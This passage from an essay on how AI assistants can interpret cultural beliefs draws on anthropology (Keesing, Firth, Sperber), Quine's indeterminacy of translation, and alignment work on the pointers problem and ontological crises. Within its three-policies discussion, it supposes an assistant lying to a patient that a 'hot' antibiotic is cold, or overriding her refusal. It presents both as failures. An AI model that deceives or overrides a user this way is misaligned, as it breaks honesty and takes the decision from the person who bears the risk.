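Roger Keesing spent almost five years among the Kwaio of Solomon Islands and published a dictionary and a grammar of their language. In 1979, he argued that they imagined their ancestors' protection as a kind of mantle around the living. Part of his evidence was that they used *'afuia*, "around", when they spoke of sacrificing for someone. He withdrew the claim in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts* (Keesing, 1989). The word had apparently just widened from "around" to "on behalf of", much as "behind" in the English phrase "I'm behind you" can express support rather than location.

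Keesing warned that anthropologists often mistake ordinary metaphors for metaphysical beliefs. English speakers talk about luck as a substance that some people have more of, and sometimes as a person. A visitor using the method Keesing had used on the Kwaio could conclude that English speakers see the world as a cosmic struggle between good luck and bad luck.

Asking people directly can make things worse if they have no theory to report. In a passage that Keesing quotes, the anthropologist Raymond Firth describes pressing people on the Pacific island of Tikopia to say what *manu* was, apart from its evidence in crops and fish. They insisted that the crops and fish were *manu*. Firth decided that any abstract power behind them was the anthropologist's invention. An assistant that asks a user to explain what makes lamb "hot" might similarly get an answer the user made up to be helpful.

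Keesing recommended looking for evidence beyond the phrase itself, in what people do and how they explain it. The Nuer statement about twins has such evidence, because the Nuer put the bodies of dead twins in trees. He also described a bias among anthropologists towards publishing cultural differences. A colleague had abandoned a paper on a community's terms for directions after realising halfway through that their system was basically the same as his own. Language models learn about small communities largely from published work, so they probably inherit this bias and represent other people as stranger than they are.

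The opposite mistake is to treat too many beliefs as metaphors. Andras Sandor's *Metaphor and belief*, which responds to an earlier article by Keesing, argues that this can be ethnocentric too, because it turns other people's facts into "meaningful fiction". The priests at Banaras, for example, would have good reason to object if a system described the purity of the Ganga as a figure of speech.

### Can behaviour settle a translation?

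The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even perfect knowledge of how people behave would not settle how to translate their words. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean the rabbit's attached parts or a brief stage in its life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

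The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she must first translate "is the same as". A rival could translate those words as "belongs with" and still translate "gavagai" as "rabbit parts". By adjusting enough other words, each of them can make their translation fit everything the speakers would ever say. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which translation is right.

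One reply is that translations can be judged by more than how well they fit speakers' behaviour. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Sperber quotes, ranks them by how simple they are, how well they preserve people's readiness to accept a sentence given what they observe, and how similar the usage is. "Rabbit" is simpler than "attached rabbit parts". Quine could accept this ranking as practical advice and still deny that the simpler translation is true. Another reply, which fits Sperber's general view, is that people share much of their psychology. Sperber cites Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's finding that a small set of basic colour categories underlies the colour terms of very different languages. If human minds group things in similar ways, the speakers probably mean rabbits.

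Quine's problem is less worrying for "hot" food than it first appears. A few meals can distinguish "high in temperature" from "warming to the body", since chilled lamb counts as warming but is cold. If no possible choice could distinguish two translations, a system would recommend the same food under either one.

Values learned from behaviour can mislead a system when it has to act in situations where it has never seen anyone choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes an underdetermination problem for value learning, in which many different values fit the same behaviour. Those values may lead to very different actions once the system can do things the person never could.

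### Values about things that may not exist

A system that has translated a belief correctly may find nothing in its own picture of the world that corresponds to it. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines a perfectly rational person who chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

E[u(X) | a]

Here u measures how good an outcome is for her, E is the average she expects according to her own model of the world, and X stands for the variables in that model. Most of these variables are *latent*, meaning she infers them instead of observing them. For example, she sees a smile and infers happiness. People value the happiness rather than the smile, and they want it to be real.

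Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which may not exist. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI system that uses her model of the world may make bad predictions, but a better model may have no variable for the ghosts' happiness.

Giving a person whatever looks best to her doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world with a hidden genocide highly because she doesn't notice it, and ranks a world with photographs of mass graves low. The system may learn that she prefers genocides to be hidden. A follow-up post, *Clarifications/Variations* (2021), adds that even with a perfect model of a person's judgment, there would be a gap between what looks good to her and what is good.

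Some folk categories are easier than ghosts to connect to something observable. A doctor who rejects humoral theory can still recognise the symptoms of *shàng huǒ*, but nothing in a chemist's model corresponds to the purity of a goddess.

An AI system can face the same problem when its own goal is defined using an inaccurate model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that adopts a better model of the world than the one used to define its goal (its *ontology*). For instance, a programmer might define the agent's goal by the movement of atoms, and the agent might then learn quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it has reinterpreted its goal.

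He suggests translating each state of the new model into the most similar states of the old one. If φ gives the probability that new state *n* corresponds to old state *o*, the value of the new state is:

U_new(n) = sum over all o of φ(o | n) × U_old(o)

A computer searches for a translation under which the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for what each action does and for what the agent will observe. De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model has it in a corridor with four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The last row of the table applies his translation to a different goal, standing on the third of the original squares.

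| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old one | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal still works because both corridors have a right-hand end. With the second goal, the agent would go to square 4. That is defensible, but square 3 would be too if what mattered was being third from the left. The choice depends on the structure of the models and takes no account of why anyone wanted the agent on that square. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

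The mourning son in Shweder's interviews should avoid chicken for the sake of his father's soul. If a system's model contains no souls but still records what the son has eaten, de Blanc's method might match "he ate chicken" with "the soul is stuck" and so preserve the rule. If the model records neither, both outcomes get the same value and the rule disappears. The son's values would then depend on a technical detail of somebody else's model. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Here, that would mean finding out what people who stop believing in the soul's journey do about the rule against chicken.

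### Three policies and three cases

A system that doesn't share a belief could follow the rule as the person states it. It could instead pursue the goal behind the rule, using its own knowledge of what works. Or it could do what the person would want if they held only true beliefs, even if that changes the goal. The table shows how each policy can go wrong.

| Case | Follow the stated rule | Serve the aim | Assume true beliefs |
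|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a needed medicine as too "hot" | She goes untreated | It may trick her into taking the medicine | It may override her refusal |
| A son avoids chicken in mourning | No problem | It may find no aim that it can serve | It may serve him chicken |
| A family wants a cook from a "pure" caste | It discriminates | It discriminates more efficiently | It may still discriminate |

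Suppose the patient has a kidney infection and needs an antibiotic that she considers "hot". She presumably wants to get well without overheating, so an assistant should first ask what happened when she took such medicines before. By "hot" she may mean that they gave her a rash or a burning stomach, which her doctor needs to know about. The doctor may also have an equally good drug that she doesn't consider hot, or a pharmacist may confirm that she can safely take this one with a cooling drink.

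If none of this works, serving her aim of getting well becomes dangerous, because the quickest way to do it might be to lie and tell her that the antibiotic is cold-natured. If she found out, she might refuse the next medicine too. Acting on what she would choose if she held true beliefs has a similar flaw. She might well take the drug if she thought it harmless, but she hasn't agreed to take it. The assistant should tell her plainly what the infection can do without treatment and urge her to talk to her doctor. An adult who understands this can still refuse. If she were refusing on behalf of her child, the case for a doctor to step in would be much stronger, because the child would bear the risk.

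The son's rule harms nobody, so an assistant that plans his meals should leave out chicken. Asking what he would want if he held only true beliefs works worst in this case. A system can't be as sure about the afterlife as it is about antibiotics. Even if it could, he might want to keep the rule for his mother's sake, or because it is how his family grieves. Nobody can say which of his values would stay the same if his beliefs changed, so there is no definite answer to what he would want.

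All three policies fail with the *cook* because the system consults only the family, not the people the rule excludes. Better information may not help, since a family could accept that nobody inherits dirt and still not want a cook from a low caste. An assistant should refuse to screen candidates by caste. It could still help the family find someone who will keep a vegetarian kitchen and bathe before cooking, since a cook from any caste can do both.

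### Deference, correction and honesty

The case for deference is partly that an assistant may have misunderstood a belief it thinks is false, as Keesing did even after years of fieldwork. The person who holds the belief also usually knows more than the assistant about her own body, family and history, and she has to live with the result.

But deferring to a belief can be condescending. Sperber was sure there was no dragon, but to spare the old man's feelings, he told Filate that he had no gun. When Filate suggested getting one, Sperber said that foreigners were good at killing dragons but not at tracking them. An honest reply might have shown more respect. Sperber later guessed that Filate would have answered it by saying he was only repeating what people who had killed such animals reported, and someone who gives reasons like that can discuss the evidence.

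Playing along about a dragon did little harm, but a patient could lose a kidney if a system did the same about an antibiotic, and she would presumably want to know if she was wrong. The case for speaking up is therefore strongest when the harm is serious and the evidence is good. This is a reason to tell her the truth, but not to make the decision for her.

A system can do this only if it separates understanding a concept from endorsing it. "Many people class this medicine as hot" reports a belief, while "this medicine is hot" asserts it. Training can blur the distinction. If raters mark down an accurate explanation of caste purity because they find the idea repugnant, a model may learn to describe caste purity as a form of hygiene, which would make it worse at recognising discriminatory requests. Graders can also make the reverse mistake of treating approval of a ritual as proof of understanding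 it, as they may have done with the magistrate and the cow dung.

### Who speaks for a community?

Members of a community often disagree about their own concepts, as the Tzeltal did about their plants. Keesing called the all-knowing native speaker, who shares every meaning with everyone else, a myth that anthropologists had created. Scholars can't take the place of such a speaker because, as Sperber writes, anthropologists have neither the authority nor the competence to speak for the people they study. He cites John Kasaipwalova, a Trobriand Islander tired of hearing about Bronislaw Malinowski's famous books on his home, who said that his people would be lost if they relied on anthropology to define their history and culture.

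A system should choose whom to consult based on what it needs to know. To learn what "hot" means in talk of hot and cold foods, it should ask people who use the word that way and record where they differ. It needs only one woman's view to plan her lunch. If her daughter thinks hot and cold foods are nonsense, that should affect only the daughter's own meals.

A rule about other people is different because those people belong to the community too. A Brahmin priest may explain caste purity more fluently than anyone, but he can't speak for a family that the rule keeps out of his kitchen. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste treated as untouchable, understood the concept at least as well as its defenders did. He campaigned against the whole system and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. Counting opinions wouldn't be fair either, because only about one in six Indians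 belongs to the castes that the law lists as formerly untouchable, and the rest could outvote them.
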